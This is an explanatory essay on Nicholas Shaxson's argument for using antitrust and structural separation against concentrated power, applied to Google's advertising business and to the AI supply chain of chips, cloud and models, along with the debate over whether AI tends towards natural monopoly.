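# Nicholas Shaxson's argument that antitrust should be central to AI governance

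## Who Nicholas Shaxson is and what antitrust does

Nicholas Shaxson (born 1966) is a British journalist and author who has written about oil money, tax havens, oversized finance and, more recently, monopoly. He holds that concentrated private power is dangerous in itself, whatever its effect on prices, and that governments should use antitrust to curb it. Antitrust, which Europeans usually call competition law, limits monopolies, harmful mergers and agreements between rivals. AI governance is a newer and looser field that covers the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of Shaxson's work concerns corporate power in general, so his views on AI are largely applications of his broader argument. Allies such as the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank, address AI more directly.

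### From oil to monopoly

Shaxson reported from Luanda for Reuters and the *Financial Times* in the early 1990s, during the Angolan civil war. His first book, *Poisoned Wells* (2007), is about Angola and five other African oil producers. In a farewell essay for the Tax Justice Network, Shaxson (2023) recalled the book's central puzzle, which was that many of these countries seemed poorer than they would have been without oil. Part of the explanation is political. Oil money comes in through the president, and politics becomes a contest for shares of it. The rest is economic. Oil raises local prices until farms and factories cannot compete with imports, an effect economists call Dutch disease. Shaxson recalled that in a Luanda market, plump Brazilian chickens cost less than scrawny Angolan ones. Educated people also leave for jobs at oil firms and banks.

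In 2006 John Christensen, a former economic adviser to the government of Jersey, called Shaxson because he wanted a writer to tell the story of tax havens. The next year Shaxson joined Christensen's campaign group, the Tax Justice Network, which then had two salaried employees. *Treasure Islands* (2011) came out of that work. It presents tax havens as central to the world economy rather than marginal, with Britain and the United States arguably the two largest.

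Christensen had watched offshore finance do to Jersey much of what oil had done to Angola. Shaxson suggested calling this the "finance curse", which became the title of a joint report in 2013 and of his 2018 book. The idea is that every country needs banks, and that more finance brings more growth up to a point, beyond which it reduces growth. Finance draws skilled people out of other industries and drives up property prices and business costs. Financiers seeking high returns start to prey on the domestic economy, and politicians come to depend on the sector they should restrain.

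The size of the damage is disputed. The economists Andrew Baker, Gerald Epstein and Juan Montecino estimated that Britain lost £4.5 trillion between 1995 and 2015, which Shaxson converted to £170,000 per household in *The Finance Curse and the £4.5 trillion hit to the UK economy*. The estimate depends heavily on how one imagines the alternative, because it compares the real economy with one in which the City of London was smaller and "focused on more useful functions", in the words of a blog post from SPERI, a political economy institute in Sheffield. The Economist doubted that finance had made other British industries uncompetitive at all. Its Schumpeter column observed that sterling had been losing value for 50 years, and that Britain's share of world manufacturing exports had been falling since the 1860s, long before the City became so powerful. It added that bankers who lost their jobs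 in London were more likely to follow the jobs abroad than to start an engineering firm in the provinces. Shaxson has conceded that an academic "counter-blast" left the picture more contested. These objections apply to the economic half of his theory but mostly not to the political half, which he carried over to monopolies.

He made that move in a long blog post of November 2019, *If tax havens scare you, monopolies should too. And vice versa*. He argues that the two problems make each other worse. A multinational can place its patents in a tax-haven subsidiary, charge its other branches royalties, and so shift taxable profit out of the countries where it does business. The tax it saves helps it buy competitors. As it grows and becomes more international, it has more places to shift profits to and can put more pressure on governments to change the rules.

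The post also included a complaint that Europe had no campaign against monopolies to match the American one. Shaxson sent it to Barry Lynn, the director of the Open Markets Institute. In late 2020 Lynn forwarded it to Michelle Meagher, a London competition lawyer who had been wondering about the same gap, and she wrote to Shaxson. Shaxson, Meagher and Christensen founded the Balanced Economy Project in 2021. The Tax Justice Network announced the group's newsletter that March and, according to Bou Mansour in *Nicholas Shaxson to lead new anti-monopoly organisation*, gave the project substantial support.

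Shaxson left the project in 2024 to write a book on monopolies and market power. ProMarket's undated author note, *Nicholas Shaxson*, says the book will be published in 2026, but as of early December there is no sign that it has appeared. Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights listed him as a Technology and Human Rights Fellow for 2025–26, in a programme with the theme "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy".

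### What antitrust authorities can do

Merger control lets an authority examine a takeover before it happens and approve it, attach conditions or block it. A horizontal merger joins direct competitors, while a vertical merger joins firms at different points of a supply chain. In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) give the example of a pesticide maker, which would make a horizontal deal by buying another pesticide maker and a vertical deal by buying a seed producer. The danger of a horizontal deal is easy to see because it removes a rival. The danger of a vertical deal is that the merged firm will use its strength in one market to squeeze competitors in the next.

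Many deals escape review because it usually depends on the turnover of the firms involved, and a young company can matter a great deal while selling very little. Of more than 250 acquisitions by Google, Blankertz and colleagues count four that the European Commission has reviewed since 2004. The Commission did not review the 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the British AI company that later developed Google's Gemini models. Minority stakes are even harder to review, since merger rules generally require a change of control. Shaxson and Rock, in a commentary for Harvard, found that Google's acquisitions fell from 39 in 2014 to three in 2024, while its investments rose from 20 in 2010 to 608 in 2024. These counts don't measure influence, and many of the stakes may give Google very little, but they do show how much corporate expansion now takes a form that merger control was not designed to examine.

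Abuse-of-dominance cases target firms that are already powerful. Neither American nor European law forbids a company from being big or winning customers with a better product. The authority has to show that the firm dominates a particular market and has used unfair means to exclude rivals or, in Europe, to exploit customers. Such cases can take a decade and often end in fines. Shaxson (2025), in *EU vs. US or People vs. Billionaires?*, calculated that the Commission had fined the five largest American technology companies about $10 billion over ten years, while their combined sales were roughly $1.6 trillion a year.

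Bans on collusion forbid companies that ought to compete from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or rig bids. This is the least controversial part of the law, and even Shaxson grants that the Commission has prosecuted cartels vigorously in some areas. He worries that the ban can also be applied to the weak, so he wants exceptions for "little people" who organise against a powerful company.

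When an authority wins a case, the remedy may be an order for the firm to change its conduct, for instance by dealing with rivals on fair terms. Structural separation goes further by forcing a company to sell or split off a business, or barring it from owning two businesses whose interests conflict. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies this way in 1984, under a settlement with the American government. Courts are wary of structural separation. Two federal judges have found that Google holds illegal monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither broke up the company (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

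Antitrust authorities intervene when there is a merger, an abuse or a cartel, and they aim to leave a market that can work without supervision. Under public-interest regulation, a firm instead stays powerful but has standing duties, such as equal access or fair pricing. A water company is the usual example, since nobody wants a second set of pipes under the street. Lynn emphasizes the American tradition of common-carrier law. According to his book *Liberty from All Masters*, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, this law made any company controlling a vital service treat everyone who depended on it "the same". The drawback of public-interest regulation is that it needs a permanent regulator, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which the regulator or its rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

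Campaigners want both antitrust and regulation. The founding statement of the Balanced Economy Project's *The Counterbalance* uses "antitrust" for competition policy alone and "antimonopoly" for competition policy together with regulation and tax.

### The consumer welfare standard

Antitrust enforcers need a test for which mergers to block, and that test has changed. Senator John Sherman, after whom the American antitrust act of 1890 is named, compared monopolists to kings and warned against an "autocrat of trade". The Second World War strengthened this view of monopoly as a political threat. According to *How Monopoly Fascism Rose Again* (Knox, 2026), a generation of Americans concluded from Nazi Germany that monopolies fuel fascism, and the Allies broke up German cartels during the occupation. After the war, American courts blocked even modest mergers. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against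 a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had less than a tenth of the local market.

In his 2025 article, Shaxson credits strong antitrust with ushering in the fast and widely shared growth of the post-war decades. In his 2019 post, he wrote only that the revival of competition "co-incided" with that growth, alongside high taxes on the wealthy, strict financial regulation and limits on capital flows. The earlier claim is safer because so many policies changed together that we cannot tell from the growth record how much antitrust contributed.

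From the 1960s a group at the University of Chicago, among them Aaron Director, Robert Bork and Richard Posner, attacked the post-war approach. Their work led to the consumer welfare standard, the idea that courts and regulators should judge companies' conduct by its effect on consumers, mainly through price, output and quality. Bork reasoned that companies often become more efficient by growing, and that consumers benefit when they do. He concluded that most mergers were harmless or useful, and that new competitors would undercut any monopolist that overcharged. US courts and regulators had largely adopted this view by the 1980s.

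Critics of the standard tend to skip a serious argument for it, which is that it gives judges one question that evidence can help to answer. Earlier courts weighed consumers, small businesses and the dispersal of power without a settled way of ranking them, and sometimes protected inefficient shops at their customers' expense. Defenders often cite the Los Angeles grocery case as an example. The standard also covers more than price, at least in principle, since a decline in quality, privacy or innovation can count as harm to consumers.

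Europe followed later. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that American authorities had approved. Washington then applied sustained pressure, and by 2004 the Commission had adopted a "more economic approach" and created the post of chief economist. By Shaxson's figures it has since blocked 15 of more than 7,000 notified mergers. That low rate, about 0.2 percent, may exaggerate the Commission's leniency, because it leaves out deals that companies dropped or changed under pressure, and many notified mergers are routine.

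Google's purchase of DoubleClick makes the critics' case more concretely. Google sold advertising space online; DoubleClick supplied the software that places adverts on publishers' pages. Competitors feared that Google would tie the two together and shut them out. Economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that reviewed the deal, replied that such a strategy could pay only under five conditions, all of which had to hold:

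- Google had to have substantial power in its own market.
- It had to tie the products together in a way that it could not easily undo.
- The second market had to have such large economies of scale that lost sales would drive rivals out.
- The two products could not be strong complements, because a monopolist then does better when the other market is competitive.
- DoubleClick's rivals had to be unable to enter Google's market themselves.

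The FTC cleared Google's purchase of DoubleClick in 2007. The European Commission followed in 2008, reasoning that Google lacked sufficient market power and would lose more from bundling than it gained. Google then combined DoubleClick's services with its own advertising exchange and favoured its own tools over competitors'. According to Blankertz and colleagues, Google's internal documents show that it keeps at least 35 cents of every dollar that passes through the system.

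The forecast was wrong. It is less clear that the consumer welfare standard was at fault, because higher advertising prices and weaker privacy also harm consumers, and an authority focused on consumers could have blocked the merger because of them. The case is stronger evidence against the burden of proof, which required opponents to meet every condition in advance.

The anti-monopoly movement consists of campaigners and scholars who want antitrust to curb private power as well as high prices. Their deeper objection is that a test centred on price misses what companies can do to suppliers, workers, newspapers and elections. Facebook and Google charge their users nothing and Amazon is cheap, so all three would pass. Lynn made this case to a general audience in *Cornered*, and Lina Khan, who had worked at his institute, chaired the FTC from 2021 until early 2025. In *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly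 Principles*, Teachout (2026) bases the movement on the premise that the democratic principles Americans apply to government must also apply to the economy.

The movement also says that the standard has failed the consumers it is meant to protect. The Balanced Economy Project cites estimates that prices worldwide rose from 10 percent above production costs in the 1980s to 60 percent. Economists disagree about how much of that rise reflects market power and how much reflects changes in how firms record their costs, so the movement's case depends more on its argument about democracy. But that argument is much harder to turn into a rule that a judge can apply.

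### The AI supply chain

AI reaches its users through a chain of industries, and a firm can hold power at any point along it. The chain starts with chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors used to train large models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with processors and rent them out. Developers use this computing power to train models. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The chain ends with the products people use, such as chatbots, search engines, coding tools and office software.

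Several companies work at more than one level. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts it into its own search engine and phone system. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) points out that Anthropic has no such chain and depends heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, even as it prepares a share sale likely to value it at well over a trillion dollars. The newsletter draws on *The Rulers*, a book in which the scholar Cecilia Rikap argues that these three cloud companies dominate networks of start-ups, suppliers and research institutes without owning them. Most of these relationships are vertical, the kind that merger authorities have handled least confidently since the Chicago school, and it is disputed whether they amount to monopoly.

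Much of the worry about rivalry between frontier labs concerns technical safety, the work of making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. The most serious fear is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

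## Shaxson's case against concentrated power and what it means for AI

Shaxson's direct statements about AI are few and short. In *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm*, Shaxson and Godfrey (2024) warned that the big technology companies were "fast locking down" AI and that, unless governments acted, it would strengthen advertising businesses that depend on surveillance. They also wanted to separate AI from the ownership and storage of data. The Carr-Ryan Center, which hosts his Harvard fellowship, goes further and describes AI as feeding "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy that collects personal data on a huge scale to predict and steer behaviour. This is the Center's view and not necessarily Shaxson's.

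Shaxson's own argument is about corporate power in general. He argues that a dominant company earns excess profits and uses them to buy influence, that weak enforcement lets it grow further, and that it eventually controls something other people can't do without.

### From profit to political power

Shaxson and Godfrey define a monopoly broadly, as a firm with large and lasting market power that can act without much regard for how competitors, customers, workers or even governments will respond. Such a firm can charge more than it could if its customers had alternatives, and Shaxson and Godfrey compare the extra charge to a private tax. For example, their own organisation estimates that excess profits in children's social care in Britain are £22,000 per child per year.

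Those profits pay for lobbyists, think tanks and sponsored academics. A company facing strong competition has little left over for this. Georg Riekeles, a former European Commission official who worked on rules for the big platforms, recalled the lobbying against those rules as "massive". Shaxson and Godfrey's one example from AI is weaker. They quote the Tony Blair Institute, which they say technology companies substantially fund, as wanting competition policy to accept AI businesses becoming giants. The full sentence, which they give in an endnote, refers to businesses "from across the UK". The institute was making a debatable argument for letting British companies grow, not defending Google.

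Industries can also gain political influence without monopoly profits. Most European and American farmers run fairly small businesses on thin margins, yet they have some of the most effective lobbies in both places. So breaking up a company might weaken its political power but leave its industry as influential as before.

Shaxson cares about influence mainly because of its effect on enforcement. In his account, law firms, economic consultancies and academics surround the competition authorities, people move back and forth between them, and the authorities end up approving almost everything. His evidence is that the Commission blocks only 0.2 percent of mergers. This matches the earlier count in Shaxson and Godfrey, 14 out of 6,462 between 2005 and 2023. That count comes from a study by Brianna Rock, who later became his co-author.

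Rock also measured a more useful figure, the share of mergers that the Commission either prohibited or discouraged through regulatory action. That share fell from 1.6 percent between 1991 and 2004 to 0.7 percent over the next nineteen years. Enforcement did weaken, then, although the Commission stopped about three times as many deals as the 0.2 percent figure implies. Lobbying could explain the decline, but it could also be that officials sincerely came to believe that most mergers are harmless, or that companies learned which deals not to propose.

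His arithmetic on fines is also right, since they come to roughly 0.06 percent of the five companies' sales. But sales are a poor measure of whether a fine deters abuse, which depends on whether the fine exceeds what the company expected to gain. The figure is also out of date, because in September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, adding about a third to Shaxson's ten-year total for all five companies.

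Weak enforcement lets a dominant firm extend its power by buying other companies. Shaxson and Godfrey count more than 1,000 companies acquired by the big technology firms, and say that no regulator blocked one of these deals until 2021. Rivals often merge in self-defence, which concentrates the market further. Eventually a firm may control what they call a chokepoint, a narrow passage between many sellers and many buyers. Oxfam's German branch found 40 arbitrary conditions and fees that large supermarkets imposed on their suppliers. One was a "wedding bonus", a contribution to the cost of the supermarket's merger. Suppliers paid because losing the chain's business would have ruined them.

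When the chokepoint is a communications platform, the same dependence gives its owner power over speech and votes. Shaxson worries that someone like Elon Musk could threaten to use a platform's algorithm to influence voters in any country that tries to regulate it, which may make governments afraid to act. Shaxson and Godfrey wrote in July 2024 that no government would dare shut down Facebook, Google Search or Amazon's marketplace. The next month a Brazilian judge blocked X for disobeying the law, and X gave in. Shaxson tells that story as a hopeful one, but it also suggests a limit to his theory, because Brazilians could manage without X for a while much more easily than they could have managed without Google Search. A chokepoint gives its owner less power when the service is easier to replace, so whether any AI company has this kind of power depends on how easily its customers could switch.

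### Google's advertising business

Shaxson's main example is the system that fills web pages with adverts. While a page loads, the publisher's software offers the empty space through an exchange, which runs an auction where software acting for advertisers bids for it. Google sells the publisher's software (DFP), runs the exchange (AdX) and supplies widely used buying tools, so it is the seller's agent, the buyer's agent and the auctioneer. A Google executive compared this to Goldman Sachs or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

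Shaxson contrasts the 35 percent that Google keeps with the 1 to 2 percent that stockbrokers typically charge. In 2024 he and Godfrey had put Google's share closer to 30 percent. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since Google's cut pays for several services and a stockbroker's commission pays for one. Other companies also took large cuts. In 2016 the *Guardian* bought some of its own advertising space to see where the money went, and found that intermediaries together took up to 70 percent. But Google's position lets it steer business between its own tools, and competitors without a full set of tools can't respond in the same way.

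In February 2025, Shaxson had reason to hope that Google would be broken up. Eighteen former European presidents and prime ministers had just called for this, and the US Justice Department and the European Commission had both raised the possibility in court or in formal charges. He thought either case could "decimate" Google's economic and political power.

The Justice Department won its case that April, when Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied its exchange to its publisher software. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes dozens of policies that Google used to disadvantage competitors. Under one, called Last Look, Google's exchange could see the best rival bid before making its own. But *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court did not find the advertisers' tools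 unlawful, so Shaxson's claim that Google has monopolised all three parts of the system goes further than the judgment.

In September 2026 Brinkema refused to order the sale of either the exchange or the publisher software. She thought a sale would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and interoperability could achieve the same result. She accepted Google's argument that courts don't order divestiture for unlawful tying, and criticised the government for having no committed buyer. She also thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Montoya, who co-wrote the Open Markets Institute's 2023 report on AI, replies that no buyer could have committed before examining the business. She adds that the judge gave too little weight to evidence that Google invented a new tactic whenever it gave up an old one. Her second point is the best argument for a breakup, because a rule against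 one tactic doesn't prevent the next.

Google must instead let its publisher software work with other exchanges as it does with its own, and share real-time auction data with them. Its most popular buying tool, AdWords, may not steer bids to Google's own exchange unless advertisers' instructions on returns call for it. A monitor and a technical committee will supervise these requirements for six years, though the government asked for fifteen. DV360, its tool for large advertisers, is exempt from the data-sharing and interoperability orders.

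The European Commission has taken a harder line on the same conduct. When it fined Google, it also took the preliminary view that only a sale of part of Google's services would end the conflicts of interest. According to Constantin, the Commission still held that view in early September 2026 but had not yet ordered a sale. European law allows a forced sale only if no rule on conduct would be equally effective, or if such a rule would burden the company more than a sale. So if the American rules seem to work, Google will have a better argument against a sale in Europe.

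Two people who wanted a stronger remedy disagree about why the American case produced so little. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute told Hendrix that the judges in both Google cases had been cowards, isolated in a public debate that Google had shaped. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton blamed the enforcers for concentrating on proving the violation and not assembling the engineers to show that a separation was practical. Kshirsagar's explanation fits Brinkema's reasons better, because several of them concern feasibility. It also gives capture a smaller role, because the authorities brought the case and won it, then lost the argument about remedies, for which they had prepared badly.

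### When to break up a company, and how

Shaxson and Godfrey don't want to break up every large company. They would leave alone a firm that grew by inventing useful things, and they accept that an aircraft maker has to be big. They would not break up a carmaker for fitting faulty parts, because the fault has nothing to do with market power. They also exempt natural monopolies such as railways, where Britain's attempt to split them up became a bureaucratic mess, with 400 people at one point employed to argue about who was to blame for late trains. They would rather require these industries to serve everyone on equal terms.

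A company is a better candidate if it grew by buying others, if it competes with businesses that depend on it, or if it has become so important that governments can't punish it. Shaxson and Godfrey look for natural places to make the cut:

- Authorities can reverse a merger, as Britain did when it ordered Facebook in 2021 to sell Giphy, a library of animated images.
- They can separate businesses whose interests conflict. Lina Khan proposed in 2017 that Amazon should not both run a marketplace and sell its own goods there.
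- They can remove the part of a company that does the damage, such as Google's advertising business.
- They can separate layers of technology, so that the company storing people's data is not the one analysing it.

They think milder measures, such as separate accounts or internal barriers between divisions, are often too weak. They would rather have a law that bans a whole class of conflicts than fight companies one at a time, partly because such a law stops separated businesses from merging again. The AT&T breakup, for example, left seven regional companies, but weaker enforcement later allowed many of them to recombine.

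The record of past breakups is encouraging, though they chose the examples. AT&T divided a million employees and 24,000 buildings in about two years. After the company that owned London's main airports was broken up, evaluations found lower costs and faster growth in passenger numbers. Software may be harder or easier to divide than buildings. A former Instagram employee told Congress that Facebook could copy the code and hand it to a new company, while Google persuaded a judge that its advertising systems were very hard to separate. Kshirsagar told Hendrix that the separation shouldn't take long if Google's AI rewrites code as well as the company's marketing suggests.

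For social media, Shaxson proposes separating the recommendation algorithm from the platform that hosts posts. People would keep their accounts and contacts on X or TikTok but choose among independent services that decide what they see. A regulator could then shut down a toxic algorithm without shutting down the platform. One worry is that the most inflammatory service would win the most users. Shaxson and Godfrey answer that competition would reduce profits enough for fines to hurt, and that no single service would be too important to close. This would make bad services easier to punish but wouldn't give users a reason to prefer good ones.

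Shaxson says breakups must come with other rules, including tax, privacy regulation and bans on discrimination. This is partly because companies can win customers by polluting more or invading privacy more deeply, and a breakup may strengthen their incentive to do so. He still thinks breakups should come early, because a less powerful company is less able to block the other rules.

### What the argument would separate in AI

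In their brief proposal for AI, Shaxson and Godfrey write that governments should at least separate the ownership of data from its storage, and its storage from its analysis, "including AI". Extending their rules to the rest of the supply chain would apply Shaxson's argument, but he has not published a plan to do so.

The most obvious conflict is between cloud computing and models. Google rents processors to Anthropic while training a competing model of its own. Google could in principle charge a rival more or make it wait longer for new chips. Structural separation would put the cloud and the model in different companies. A similar conflict arises between models and products when a lab sells its model to firms that make coding tools while also selling its own. That lab is in the same position as Amazon in its marketplace. Separation would either force the lab to sell its product business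 or bar it from entering its customers' markets.

Shaxson's tests don't all favour a breakup. Google acquired DeepMind, which counts towards separating it, but twelve years of shared research would make the purchase hard to reverse. Relying heavily on Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, Shaxson and Godfrey also say that most dominant firms exhausted their economies of scale long ago. That is doubtful in AI, because a lab pays to train a model once and can spread the cost over any number of users. This weakens the case for splitting a lab in two. It matters less for separating cloud companies from labs, since each could stay as large as before. The labs would, however, have to replace the money they now get from cloud companies.

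In the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), Lynn, Max von Thun and Montoya argued that a handful of companies were using their existing monopolies, and co-opting other firms, to take control of AI, and they wanted competition policy to stop this. Shaxson and Godfrey cite this work in support of their own warnings, so the two groups' warnings are not independent of each other.

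The institute later turned to cloud computing. According to a column in The Nation (2025), its complaints include opaque prices, different charges for the same service, and obstacles to switching providers. For now, it proposes public-interest regulation, with fair and equal access, public oversight and control of rates. The Nation reports that it also wants Amazon, Google and Microsoft to divest their interests, arguing that essential services and monopoly ownership cannot coexist. Regulation could begin sooner than a forced sale, and would help AI developers even if the sale never happened. But setting fair rates for computing power is difficult while chips and prices change every few months, and the cloud companies know their costs far better than a regulator would.

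Most recently the institute has looked at AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant or comparing health insurance plans. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, introduces the institute's report and warns that a few corporations could control these agents. Shaxson's advertising example applies well to agents, because an agent stands between a buyer and many sellers, and its owner may also run a shop or sell advertising. By his reasoning, that owner should not profit from the choices the agent makes on the buyer's behalf.

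### Is monopoly the right target?

One objection is that the power of technology platforms rests on ties to Wall Street and Washington, which antitrust cannot cut. Investors supply the capital, while governments buy the services and treat the companies as national assets. If such a company is broken up, its parts may keep the same shareholders and government allies. Recent history partly supports this objection. The Biden administration challenged Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as The Nation (2026) recounts, but Google was not broken up after either of its trials.

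Acemoglu (2025), a Nobel laureate in economics, reverses the argument in *The US ruled against Google's monopoly*, saying that the technology giants embedded themselves in government because of decades of antitrust failure. On this view, market power produced their ties to Washington, and a breakup would cut off the money that maintains those ties. That is plausible for Google, which earns enormous sums from its advertising system, but less so for frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised vast amounts from investors and can afford lobbyists without monopoly profit.

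Enforcement also depends on politics. Lynn told Hendrix that the advertising case suffered when the Trump administration's lawyers took over from Biden's. A completed breakup would at least need less continuing political will than years of supervision. Antitrust can remove one source of political power, but the others would require rules on lobbying, campaign money and government contracts.

Critics can also say that the movement blames monopoly for too much. Shaxson and Godfrey suggest that breakups could help with inequality, fake news, climate change, weak trade unions and dependence on Taiwanese chips. A partial defence is that corporate power can obstruct reform in many areas even if it didn't originally cause every problem. They also offer a good test, telling governments to check that a company's misdeeds really come from its market power.

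Some of their examples pass, such as publishers losing advertising money directly because Google sits between them and advertisers. The climate change example mostly fails, since oil companies in a competitive market would still sell oil, possibly at a lower price. Shaxson also cites research in which users of TikTok or X were more sceptical of vaccines and climate change. But sceptics may prefer those platforms, and neither is a monopoly in the way Google Search is.

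The same test is useful for AI. If a cloud company overcharges a rival lab, market power is the likely cause and antitrust is a suitable remedy. But a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice may do so because of a flaw in the model that would exist whoever owned it.

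## Whether AI is becoming a monopoly

An AI company can behave as Shaxson fears only if the people who depend on it have no alternative. That is nearly true of some companies in the AI supply chain and clearly false of others. Many scholars who disagree about whether AI is becoming a monopoly are looking at different parts of the chain.

### The case that AI tends towards monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. It usually arises when a product is expensive to create and cheap to supply to each extra customer, as an AI model is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year to run for each customer. With 100 million customers, a single company spends $1.5 billion, or $15 per customer. If two companies each train a model and share the customers equally, they spend $2.5 billion in total, or $25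 per customer. If they compete on price, each will cut towards the $5 that one more customer costs, and neither will recover its $1 billion.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied this reasoning to the most capable models. They thought that training would be most efficient if one company did it, because rivals duplicate each other's work, but that this company could then overcharge. So they suggested regulating the leading labs somewhat like utilities, though they expected intense competition among less capable models. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though the paper's conclusion does not favor them.

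When they wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had overtaken the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92 percent. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) called the competition fierce and argued more carefully that if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer labs. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year, but they didn't know whether the cost or the market would grow faster.

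They also worried about a shake-out like the one among early internet platforms, where companies lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. The lab with the best AI model might also pull ahead of its rivals, because it can use that model to build the next one sooner. Their evidence in 2024 was that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still share the lead in public models. That is mild evidence against one lab pulling far ahead, though a lab could have a larger lead with models it hasn't released.

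The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) examine the whole AI supply chain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. New AI applications appear constantly, but they run on models, cloud services and chips that a few companies control. A company that controls one layer can favour its own products in the next, copy its customers' ideas or make it expensive for them to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman think this structure is stable even though the technology changes quickly. They therefore want structural separation, equal-access rules and public alternatives now, before the companies become too entrenched to regulate.

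### The case that it does not

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the natural-monopoly argument. Both have positions with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so they are not obvious apologists for the industry. They limit their claim to general-purpose models and grant in a footnote that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated.

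Goldstein and Salib start with the size of training costs relative to the market. In the illustration above, a billion customers would bring the cost down to $6 each with one company and $7 each with two, so duplication would be only slightly wasteful. Their rough figures for OpenAI are similar, with perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run the service and more than $10 billion in revenue. This shows that the market can support several labs, but not that several would cost as little as one. It also leaves out research, salaries, failed experiments and the next model. Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' losses mostly to investment in growth, but a lab that has to keep investing to stay competitive can't treat that spending as optional.

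Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Each further gain in ability also takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a company that spends far less than the leader can still come close. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, but in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a better model that it had trained for a little over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib draw a comparison with railways, where a second line would soon have been cheap enough to build if the price of laying track had halved every eight months.

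The $5 million figure is questionable. ICLE's *DeepSeek Shows There's No AI Monopoly* relies on it too, but the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who is also sceptical of antitrust action in AI, points to estimates of about $500 million that include research and infrastructure. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure omits similar costs, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek worked out. This is a good answer for a company that wants to copy last year's model, but less so for one that wants to keep up with new models, because each new model requires some new research.

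They also doubt that AI will become concentrated the way social media did, with users attracting more users. The fear is that a popular chatbot collects more data, improves, and becomes more popular still. But labs now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that got them right. Well-designed problems matter more for this than a large number of users. Korinek and Vipra had already judged these network effects to be much weaker in AI than on platforms, so the two sides disagree less on this point than it may seem. They put more weight on habit, which makes users slow to leave even when a rival is as good.

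*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) examines the links between layers, using Microsoft's investment of about $13 billion in OpenAI as its main example. Barnett sees a division of labour in which OpenAI was good at building models and Microsoft had the money and data centres without which OpenAI might still be obscure. He answers the worry that a cloud company will extend its power into models with an argument from the Chicago school. A company with a monopoly over some input can already charge the full monopoly price for it, so it gains no second monopoly profit by taking over the next market. He accepts an exception where a company cuts off rivals' supplies or customers, as Microsoft did to the browser company Netscape in the 1990s. But OpenAI's deal has become less exclusive, since Microsoft began as its only cloud provider, kept only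 a right of first refusal from January 2025, and gave that up that October.

AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes the same partnership as a trap, in which Microsoft locked OpenAI into billions of dollars of cloud spending and took a share of its future revenue. Both descriptions are partly true. The October 2025 agreement freed OpenAI to use other clouds, but it committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft and left Microsoft with a stake of about 27 percent. Microsoft therefore has little reason to cut OpenAI off. It also has less reason to compete hard with OpenAI, and weaker competition would harm customers, a harm that Barnett's focus on exclusivity tends to miss.

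The International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank whose past donors include Google, argues in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* that several years of investigation have found neither lasting market power nor demonstrable harm to competition. That describes the market for AI models reasonably well so far, but it is a weak basis for predicting the market's future, because we would see low prices and heavy losses both in a market that stays competitive and in one heading for a shake-out. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finds that labs' models have repeatedly overtaken each other while prices fell. It still expects the risks to competition to grow, because a few companies control the computing power, data and skills.

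### Chips, cloud and models in late 2026

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which authorities use to screen mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a market with four equal firms scores 2,500 and one with a single firm scores 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

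| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | not calculated |
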